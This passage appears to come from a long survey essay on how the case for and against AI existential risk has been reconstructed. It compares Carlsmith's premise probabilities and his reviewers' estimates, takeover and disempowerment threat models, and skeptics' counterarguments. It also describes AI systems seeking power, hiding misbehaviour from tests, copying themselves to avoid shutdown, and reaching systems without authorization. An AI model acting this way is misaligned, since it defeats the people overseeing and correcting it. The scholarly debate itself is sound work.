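Perhaps optimists state the case so differently because there is no single case to state. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, three founders of Mechanize, a company that hopes to automate all valuable work, wrote that they wanted to engage with their critics but could find "no single text that unifies the AI safety community" (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, as the nearest thing to one, then objected that it relies on parables and never lays out its premises cleanly.

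They nevertheless restated its thesis in two sentences, saying that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from human ones, and that once these systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. This fairly summarizes MIRI's third and fourth points.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a commenter who signs as S.K. went through the essay paragraph by paragraph. S.K. replied that the book's arguments fit easily into a few phrases, and summarized most of the early chapters in about a sentence each. S.K. also conceded that Yudkowsky's love of metaphor is an unfortunate quirk that makes the arguments look weaker. Anyone who wanted the premises in order could have read *The Problem*, which had been on MIRI's website for nine months and which MIRI wrote independently of the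 book.

The complaint is therefore weak against MIRI but has some merit against the concerned camp as a whole. Christiano shares much of MIRI's worry but rejects the comparison with evolution that the Mechanize founders spent much of their essay attacking. Even a complete refutation of that comparison would leave him about as worried as before. A critic can still answer both MIRI and Christiano in separate essays, but that takes more work.

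Barnett and colleagues misstated what the theory predicts. People use AI in millions of situations, they wrote, yet rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone, "as Y&S's theory would most naturally predict". MIRI predicts nearly the opposite, that a system which cannot yet win will behave well. S.K. similarly replied that no existing model could take over or survive on its own, so it would gain nothing by trying. But this correction supports Barnett and colleagues' main charge. If a friendly system and a hostile one waiting until it could win would both behave well now, good behavior can't count against the theory, and they were right to ask what evidence would.

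When supporters of Barnett and colleagues shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter called the alienness of AI preferences a red herring, because humans have conflicting preferences too and a single superintelligent human would also be dangerous. The commenter wished the founders had strengthened the argument before refuting it. Another reader answered that the original needed refuting because so many people believe it, and that dropping the alien preferences would make it a different argument. Both requests were reasonable, but the founders could not have written one restatement that both strengthened the argument and stayed recognizable to the people who believe it.

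Much of the rest of the discussion was about money. One reader said they could not trust an attack on AI safety from people whose business is to speed up AI. Another pointed out that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year. Barnett replied that he had argued the same views in public since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. The reader who first recommended the essay regretted that only one comment addressed its substance.

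### A text that both sides signed

Opponents can avoid misstating each other by writing together. "AI 2027", published by Kokotajlo's team in April 2025, describes how superintelligence could arrive within a few years. "AI as Normal Technology", published the same month by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Members of the two teams met at a workshop that July, spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, who also attended, wrote a first draft of what they had in common, and the rest revised it until it represented their views.

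Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists eleven points of agreement, and under many of them each side says what it still disputes. In it, "strong AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply.

| What both sides signed | What the "AI 2027" authors add | What Narayanan and Kapoor add |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Their median dates are 2030, 2033 and 2035 | They don't expect it any time soon |
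| AI may outscore the best humans on most current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Some benchmarks are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | High scores don't mean AI can do the job, and humans will be better at many jobs for at least 50 years |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | It will very soon afterwards matter more than any technology ever has | It will spread slowly, and people will still have plenty to do |
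| Alignment is unsolved, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Solving it is vital, because other controls will fail against superhuman AI | Other ways of controlling AI will help to manage its effects |
| Very rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion | A shortage of real-world data, among other things, could prevent one |

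They also agreed that current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and that governments need more expertise of their own.

Of MIRI's five points, the text makes the third most strongly. Two well-known skeptics signed a statement that AI systems will, on the current path, continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. The text contains nothing like MIRI's fourth point, and it proposes transparency and audits instead of a worldwide ban. The agreement that strong AGI within a decade "would not be a normal technology" is a smaller concession than it sounds, because Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI can come only from long contact with the real world. If it did arrive that soon, their view would already have failed.

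The biggest dispute is over whether AI will start to improve itself without human help. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the "AI 2027" team's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls the disagreement "paradigmatic". The team expects a self-improvement loop within two to ten years and thinks it will make every argument about AI's limits irrelevant.

Both sides approved every line of the joint text, so it passes the test of recognition better than any optimist's summary, though both sides could still be wrong. The signatories agreed that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. By November 2026, Williams could cite an AI-produced solution to a Millennium Prize problem and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician had found with Claude. If mathematics counts as science, the forecast was probably too cautious,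 and because both sides shared it, neither corrected the other.

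## How do philosophers break the case for AI risk into premises?

The founders of Mechanize complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never laid out their premises clearly. Philosophers who write about AI risk usually begin by stating the case as a numbered list of premises and a conclusion that should follow from them.

Philosophers break the case for AI risk into premises partly to catch mistakes. An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are true. Suppose someone argues, "AI will become more powerful than humanity. A system that powerful would destroy us if it had bad goals. So AI will destroy us." This argument is invalid, though it sounds complete, because it lacks the premise that AI will have bad goals. Once that premise is added, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. A critic can then say which one instead of dismissing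 the whole argument as science fiction, and the other side knows what it has to defend.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Grace's three-part outline is a loose list of premises. Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, had already written a stricter one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He set out six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability. He was worried himself, but he hoped the format would help people disagree productively.

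His argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. They also understand what they could gain by having power over people. He avoided relying on utility maximization, which Grace later questioned.

The table paraphrases his premises, using short names that he adopted later. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

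| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Probability that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: they will have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty: systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
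| High-Impact Failures: some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss of power will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The whole product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%.

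His two lowest numbers are for Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment. He expected a perfectly safe system to be very hard to build, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it will encounter. Training strongly against visible power-seeking might achieve much of that, and he expected tests to reveal many of the remaining problems. On Disempowerment, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that damage on this scale is very far from ending human control.

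Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. When he entered low and high estimates for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not change the numbers for the individual premises.

The Timelines and Incentives premises look much more likely to be true now than in 2021, because people already use AI agents widely and AI has solved famous open problems. Treating both as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other four probabilities gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. Even this may be too low, since he chose those four partly in the expectation that people would have decades to prepare.

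### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Soares reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He praised it as clear and well-reasoned but thought 5% was much too low. He used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, which has three premises: people can build such systems, safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

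Soares also objected to the method. People who want to seem reasonable tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so they give each step something like 50%. An argument with *n* steps then comes out at about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever its subject. Six steps give 1 in 64, or 1.6%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that the number of steps had produced it. He called this the "multi-stage fallacy". His own off-the-cuff estimate using all six premises was 69%, eight points lower than his estimate using three.

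The fallacy distorts an estimate most when the steps share a cause. Suppose a disaster takes three steps, and the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. In a careless world each step has a 90% chance of happening, and in a careful world it has a 10% chance. If you don't know which world you live in, each step looks 50% likely, and multiplying gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, the average of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1. If the first step happens, the world is probably careless, so the second becomes 82% likely. If both happen, the third becomes 89% likely. Multiplying 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 also gives 36.5%.

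Multiplying the probabilities is therefore fine if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, as Carlsmith intended. But people may write down 50% where they should write 82% or 89%, because it is hard to imagine what they would believe after several bad surprises.

The product also leaves out other routes to disaster. In the same example, if there is a 10% chance of catastrophe by another route whenever the three-step one fails, the total rises to about 43%. Carlsmith acknowledged in his report that there are other routes. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

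Carlsmith's main reply to Soares was that some arguments do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should split the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. He thought every version of the case for AI risk needs about three parts: advanced AI arrives, alignment is hard, and people fail at it. If a hidden factor such as an incompetent society connects the steps, a good argument should make that factor a premise. But some of the steps seem barely connected, since the difficulty of alignment has little to do with how soon AI arrives. In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that failing to split up a claim is also risky, because it can hide how many things must go wrong.

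Some evidence suggests that Soares was right about the direction of the bias. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2023) reported estimates that the forecasting company Good Judgment collected from a group of superforecasters. Their median probabilities for his six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median estimate of the overall probability was 1%. Some of that gap may be an artifact, because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products. But the same pattern appears in the estimates of one person, Kokotajlo, who also reviewed the report. His six probabilities multiply to 44%, and his overall estimate was 65%.

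But the bias can't explain most of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares. It should be fairly small with only three premises, yet their estimates were still 5% and 77% because they disagreed about the premises themselves.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy published a dozen reviews of the report. The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Soares. Half were 2% or lower. The table shows some of these estimates, including those of the researcher Ben Garfinkel, the philosopher David Wallace and the forecaster Eli Lifland, along with the superforecasters' final medians from 2023.

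| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
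| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Thorstad and Kokotajlo almost agree about Timelines and exactly agree about Catastrophe. Their overall estimates still differ by a factor of about three million, mostly because of Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment. If they had compared only their totals, they could not have known which premises they disagreed about, and they might have argued about how fast AI is improving instead.

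Wallace's 2% estimate mainly reflects doubts about timing. If the systems Carlsmith described do arrive, Wallace's other numbers imply about a 17% chance of disempowerment (0.80 × 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.75). Evidence of fast progress should therefore worry him a great deal, but it should hardly affect Thorstad.

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the rest. They gave Disempowerment 5%, while Carlsmith gave it 40% and Kokotajlo 95%, which reflects a wide disagreement over what happens after an AI system causes enormous damage. Much of that disagreement depends on "warning shots", failures that are bad enough to alarm people but small enough to survive.

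Carlsmith thought warning shots would help but might not be enough. Like the pessimists Shah described, he worried that developers would patch only the visible fault. For example, a system that loses points for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that people can detect. More capable systems would be better at predicting which misbehavior people would catch, so the warnings could stop while the problem remained. Some developers would also continue despite the warnings. He noted that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and warnings have not solved climate change.

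Soares was more pessimistic. He thought few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, which would make large warning shots rare. He also thought society would waste any that came. He wrote that COVID was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and he bet that it would not even end gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them.

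Carlsmith found the COVID example fairly compelling. But he imagined a rogue AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, and he expected the response to include research bans and perhaps threats to bomb other countries' computing centers. He also mentioned the reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island. Soares conceded that a disaster like the one Carlsmith described might be enough, but he didn't expect one, because it would take an AI within a narrow range of ability.

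Carlsmith and Soares therefore disagreed mainly about the width of that range, which nobody has measured. The unauthorized access to real systems that Anthropic reported in 2026 is on Carlsmith's list of early warning signs. It doesn't count against Soares's claim, which was about failures many thousands of times larger.

The superforecasters' low numbers led Carlsmith to lower his own estimate somewhat. He reasoned that high numbers from them would have made him more confident, so low numbers had to make him less so. But they did not change his mind much. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he explained that their written arguments had not moved him, that he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on long-term questions, and that he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people gave lower numbers than he did. He also saw their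 40% for Catastrophe as a judgment about ethics as much as a forecast, though replacing it with his 95% raises the product of their probabilities only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

A list of premises like the one in the table conveys what someone believes much better than why they are so sure of it. One reader of the exchange between Soares and Carlsmith gave the pessimists' claims about alignment a decent chance of being true, but could not pass an ideological Turing test for someone more than 95% certain of them.

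### Shorter versions and a missing premise

Carlsmith's conclusion was that catastrophe has a disturbing chance of happening. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argued for something stronger, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, for example by causing extinction. Dung's argument has four main premises:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity.
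2. If they can build it, they will, because of incentives and the difficulty of coordinating.
3. Some of this AI will be misaligned, because alignment seems technically hard and many different groups might build powerful AI.
4. Misaligned AI of this kind will try to disempower humanity, because doing so is useful for a wide range of misaligned goals.

Dung then adds that if AI is capable of disempowering humanity and tries to, it will succeed. Whether this is true depends on what "capable" means. If it means that AI would win against any resistance people could offer, this premise is true by definition, but the first premise becomes a much bigger claim. If it means only that AI could win with some luck, some attempts will fail. Carlsmith's list makes this easier to see because he gave the contest between AI and people its own premise, Disempowerment, which he put at 40%.

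Four premises are easier to remember than six, but they have to be very likely to support a conclusion that something "will" happen. Even if the premises guarantee the conclusion, a reader has to give each one about an 84% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, for the conclusion to be more likely than not (0.84⁴ ≈ 50%).

Dung's fourth premise moves from what would be useful to an AI to what the AI will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this move needs much more support than it usually gets. He took Carlsmith's six premises almost word for word, which is a simple way for a skeptic to avoid attacking a strawman. He observed that people usually defend the premises about alignment and power-seeking by appealing to instrumental convergence, and he separated three claims that they tend to run together:

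- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

Philosophers often state only the weakest of the three versions of instrumental convergence. For example, in *Artificial intelligence*, a review of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) define it as the claim that gathering resources, improving oneself and resisting shutdown are useful for a wide variety of goals. Thorstad says the case for catastrophe needs the strongest version. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away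 with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

He has found a real gap, and his point resembles Grace's complaint that the basic case needs a strong form of instrumental convergence. But his third claim may be stronger than Carlsmith's version requires. Carlsmith needs only some of the systems in use to seek power, not a wide range of intelligent agents, and the damage can add up across many systems even if none of them aims to rule the world. However, if only a few systems seek power, people and the better-behaved systems have a better chance of stopping them, which anyone relying on this reply has to address.

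Thorstad also restated each premise as a plain claim that doesn't assume the earlier ones are true. This suits a critic who wants to show that one premise is unsupported, but nobody should multiply the probabilities of premises in this form.

Other critics deny other premises. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales points out that much of the discussion focuses on showing that AI systems might seize vast power, which does not yet establish that humans would be disempowered. If power is like land, people lose whatever AI takes, but if it is more like knowledge, AI could gain a great deal while people kept what they had. Carlsmith's list includes a premise about human disempowerment, but looser versions of the argument often stop once AI has become powerful. Thorstad notes that some philosophers would deny even Catastrophe, perhaps because they think a world without humans would be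 no worse, or that our replacements might be wiser than we are. These philosophers could accept every prediction in the argument, a position that would alarm most other skeptics.

### Survival stories

All these lists describe how humanity could lose. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead asked what would have to be true for humanity to survive. They began with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise is false, and they described four main ways this could happen.

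| Story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI | Progress has been fast, with a great deal of money and talent behind it | Very little |
| Cultural plateau | The world bans research that makes AI more capable | Developers are in a race, and each would gain by continuing | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
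| Alignment | AI systems' goals prevent them from destroying humanity | Resources are scarce, and people plan to control AI, so its goals will probably conflict with ours | Create conditions in which AI is content to coexist with people |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | More powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, and reliability has limits | Work hard to prevent accidents and to monitor AI |

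Cappelen and colleagues also argued that a technical plateau would help only if it came early. They credited Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini with the idea that millions of AI systems no smarter than people could be dangerous if the systems ran much of the economy and many weapons.

They compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese. As with Christiano's saving throws, an accident has to get past all of them. To estimate the chance of doom, they take the stories in order, estimate how likely each is to fail if the earlier ones have failed, and multiply these probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a technical plateau has a 20% chance of saving humanity, a ban 10%, alignment 50% and oversight 30%. The chance that all four fail is then 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.70, or about 25%.

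They conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in these stories to rule out any significant risk. The arithmetic gives this only modest support, since an optimist needs only about 68% confidence in each story to get the risk below 1%. But that confidence is harder to justify than it may seem, because each number assumes that the earlier stories have failed. Someone who has just learned that the world tried and failed to ban dangerous AI may not be 68% sure that the same world will monitor it well.

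Their estimate also covers a few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith's stops at 2070 and Dung's at 2100. A 0.01% chance of catastrophe each year comes to about 1% over a century and about 26% over three thousand years, so someone could doubt that catastrophe is likely this century and still accept their estimate. They also count as survival a world in which AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives. Carlsmith might count that world as disempowerment.

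In responding to replies from the philosopher Rory Svarc and others, Cappelen and colleagues considered the objection that instrumental convergence may not push AI all the way to catastrophe, which is close to the gap Thorstad describes. They also doubted that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. The example of human states did not reassure them, because states might also cause an extinction-level catastrophe over thousands of years.

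The survival stories are mainly meant to shift the burden of proof. When someone tells a story about how AI destroys humanity, people naturally call it speculative. Cappelen and colleagues want skeptics to tell their own story about how humanity survives, which may be just as speculative. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), one of the replies, describes this shift as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then working out how humanity could be saved.

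The change is smaller than it seems. Any one of the four stories is enough for survival, so doom still requires all four to fail, and the calculation still favours the optimist. Carlsmith had also tried positive wording in his appendix to see whether the framing mattered. He listed the ways his premises could be false and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the same result as with his original wording.

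Soares had wanted a more thorough reversal, with a list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might not need all three to survive, since even a mediocre research community could solve an easy enough problem.

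The effect of these choices is easiest to see with a person who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question:

| Argument | Resulting chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | 1.6% |
| Four survival stories | 6.25% |
| Carlsmith's three premises | 12.5% |
| Soares's example, if survival needs all three conditions | 87.5% |

With the same lack of information, the person would count as a skeptic on one list and as one of the most worried people in the debate on another. As with Birnbaum's six steps, the choice of list favours one side.

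Favouring one side in this way makes sense for some decisions. Regulators make drug companies show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, because wrongly approving a dangerous drug can be worse than delaying a good one. But the rule is not evidence of how dangerous a particular drug is. Similarly, the survival stories are a reasonable basis for asking AI developers to explain how things will go well, but a skeptic's failure to tell a convincing story is only weak evidence that AI will destroy humanity.

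## How have scholars reconstructed the case against AI existential risk?

Philosophers have put much more work into the case for AI risk than into the case against it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observed that skeptics mostly argue in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and that few scholars have developed these arguments rigorously. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the three skeptical arguments they thought most popular, each as a set of premises and a conclusion.

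They drew on remarks by real critics but said they attributed the premises to nobody, because they cared more about the reasoning than about what any one person believes. The arguments may therefore not match any skeptic's actual view. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so someone on the side worried about AI risk has again helped to reconstruct the skeptics' case.

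### Distraction from present harms

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to focus on laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI causes today.
3. So it distracts people from those harms.

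A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms, as has the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. Swoboda and colleagues found this argument largely unsupported. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, but they thought ChatGPT was a likelier cause than warnings about extinction. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were right. Google searches and funding suggest that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased.

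A skeptic can answer that this last piece of evidence doesn't compare attention to present harms with what it would have been without talk of extinction. Suppose that attention rose from 100 units to 150 after ChatGPT but would have risen to 180 if nobody had mentioned extinction. Talk of extinction would then have reduced that attention by 30 units. Swoboda and colleagues rejected the claim about investment because nobody has shown that the warnings caused the investment, but they accepted a trend alone as evidence against distraction.

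Their version is also harder to defend than necessary, since it lists four effects and a skeptic needs only one. They conceded that there may be some distraction. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this useless. The conclusion doesn't specify how much distraction, so even the amount they conceded could make it true.

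### Human frailty

The second argument is that people should fix familiar human failings instead of studying superintelligence. These failings include designers overlooking a bad outcome, users trusting a system too much, and regulators serving their own interests.

1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can keep the risk small by reducing the relevant frailties.
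3. People have other good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
4. If they can keep the risk small in this way, and have other reasons to do it, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.
5. So there is little need to spend much on them.

Swoboda and colleagues doubted the first premise because researchers who don't know of one another might each do careful work and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. If a defender calls their failure to coordinate another frailty, then every technological disaster comes from human frailty, and the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Swoboda and colleagues also objected to the fourth premise, because people may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which frailties matter.

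The second premise is also weak. A house fire needs oxygen, but nobody prevents fires by removing the oxygen from houses. Swoboda and colleagues similarly worried that human limitations may be too deep for people to monitor very advanced AI, however hard they try.

The skeptic's best option is to make a weaker claim, that the next dollar should perhaps go to independent audits, better security and accident reporting because these would help whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. This drops the claim that there is "little need" to study takeover but still gives it lower priority. An opponent would have to show that the next dollar does more good elsewhere, and the formal argument doesn't compare how much good each use would do.

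### Checkpoints

Pinker wrote in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one". The third argument extends this advice to later stages.

1. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, the world would have to pass several checkpoints.
2. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it runs on, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down when it becomes a threat.
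3. At any checkpoint, people can intervene.
4. So people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues thought anyone relying on the checkpoints after the first underestimates a superintelligence. It could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They found the first checkpoint more promising, but people would have to recognize a dangerous system before building it and then agree not to build it. No leading AI company joined the pause proposed in 2023.

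A skeptic can reply that most of the later checkpoints could come before superintelligence. Governments can decide now whether to connect AI to weapons, and an economy will automate over years, while the systems are still weak enough to stop. This is a much better argument, and it resembles the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues. But it depends on people noticing when they are passing a checkpoint. In security tests in 2026, Anthropic's models reached real systems through a setup error, which is a small example of people failing to notice.

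The conclusion is also only that people *can* prevent a catastrophe, which even MIRI accepts. A skeptic needs a further premise, that people probably *will* intervene in time, and most of Swoboda and colleagues' objections are really to this missing premise.

Even if sound, none of the three arguments shows that the risk is low. The first is about attention, the second about spending, and the third about what people are able to do. They may well be the most popular arguments against worrying about AI, but a skeptic who thinks the basic case is false would probably choose others.

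### Two kinds of intelligence

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told a newspaper in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. Swoboda and colleagues quoted this remark without rebuilding the argument behind it. Two philosophers had already published a version. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduced the case for risk to two premises:

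1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The second premise is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is why people imagine a brilliant machine that cares only about paperclips.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which would make the argument invalid. In the first premise, it means general intelligence like that of humans, but greater, which lets a system look beyond its task and understand the world well enough to escape control. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a goal someone else has set.

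They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that an AI would need to think like the general to take over the world. But a general can also ask which goals matter, so they see no reason why a superintelligent AI would never ask whether paperclips matter.

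Müller and Cannon also imagine "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved Go program. In the usual stories, such a system can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it never thinks that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call it arbitrary to treat the first three thoughts as possible and the last as impossible.

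The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In his view, a superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals, but it could judge them only by its current goal. A paperclip maximizer deciding whether to switch to preserving ecosystems would pick whichever option leads to more paperclips, so it would usually keep its current goal.

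He allowed for odd exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximizer changed its goal, and promise to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The maximizer would then change its goal because doing so would leave more paperclips than refusing.

Häggström gave a similar answer about the thoughts the Go player lacks. He argued that it can consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility", but that the claim is false by the player's own measure, which counts only games won. Intelligence includes not believing false things, so a smarter system might be less likely to conclude that killing everyone has negative utility, just as it would be less likely to decide that the moon is made of green cheese.

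This reply shows that the usual stories are at least consistent, since a con artist can understand why fraud is wrong and still commit it. But Häggström admitted that his defense is partly circular. When someone asked why the AI couldn't recognize a worthier goal and adopt it, he answered that such an AI was never really a paperclip maximizer. That assumes a system can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what he was trying to defend.

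He also conceded that the case for risk would probably fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them will act on them. He doubted that all three hold but gave it some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. He put the risk at around 10% over the next hundred years.

AI systems that can revise their goals may still endanger people, because they might reason their way out of good goals as well as bad ones. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction is ethically the best outcome, and that a superintelligence might come to accept this view. They say that calling this a "risk" would miss the spirit of the word, but people who want to survive would still consider it one.

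Their objection doesn't prove that the standard argument is unsound, because it doesn't rule out a system that understands ethics and is unmoved by it. It is more useful as a prediction about the systems people will build. Perhaps a mind flexible enough to redefine its problems would seldom keep a foolish goal. Häggström himself thought that how often an AI reflects on its final goals might depend on its design, and he mentioned that an AI's goals might drift until they settle at one of a limited number of points. The alignment problem would then be to start the AI with goals near a good settling point.

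Müller and Cannon did better than most critics at checking their account of the other side. Häggström accepted that the two premises capture an important part of how many people in the field think. Cannon also posted the argument on LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, and asked readers to find mistakes in it. Müller and Cannon end their paper by saying that they could well be wrong and that existential risk from AI is worth investigating.

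### Premises from a podcast

All these reconstructions depend on a few scholars choosing which arguments to include. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) had language models reconstruct hundreds of arguments from both sides, using interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, which often last two or three hours. They released a first version in December 2025 and a revised version with more arguments in September 2026.

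Two models separately read the material and listed each speaker's conclusions, the premises behind them and the links between premises. A third model compared the two results and chose between them or combined them. In the first version, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the lists, and GPT-4.1 compared them.

The revised study covers episodes 1 to 493 and contains 1,943 conclusions. Of these, 209 concern existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Two human coders checked a sample covering thirty speakers and accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation.

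The models then compared 9,182 pairs of conclusions about existential risk, each made up of an optimistic conclusion and a pessimistic one from a different speaker. They found contradictions in 82% of these pairs, but in only 37% of the pairs on jobs. For each contradictory pair, the models looked for "root" disagreements, those that don't depend on any other disagreement. The table gives examples from Yann LeCun, the optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, the pessimist, with rounded shares for the debate on existential risk.

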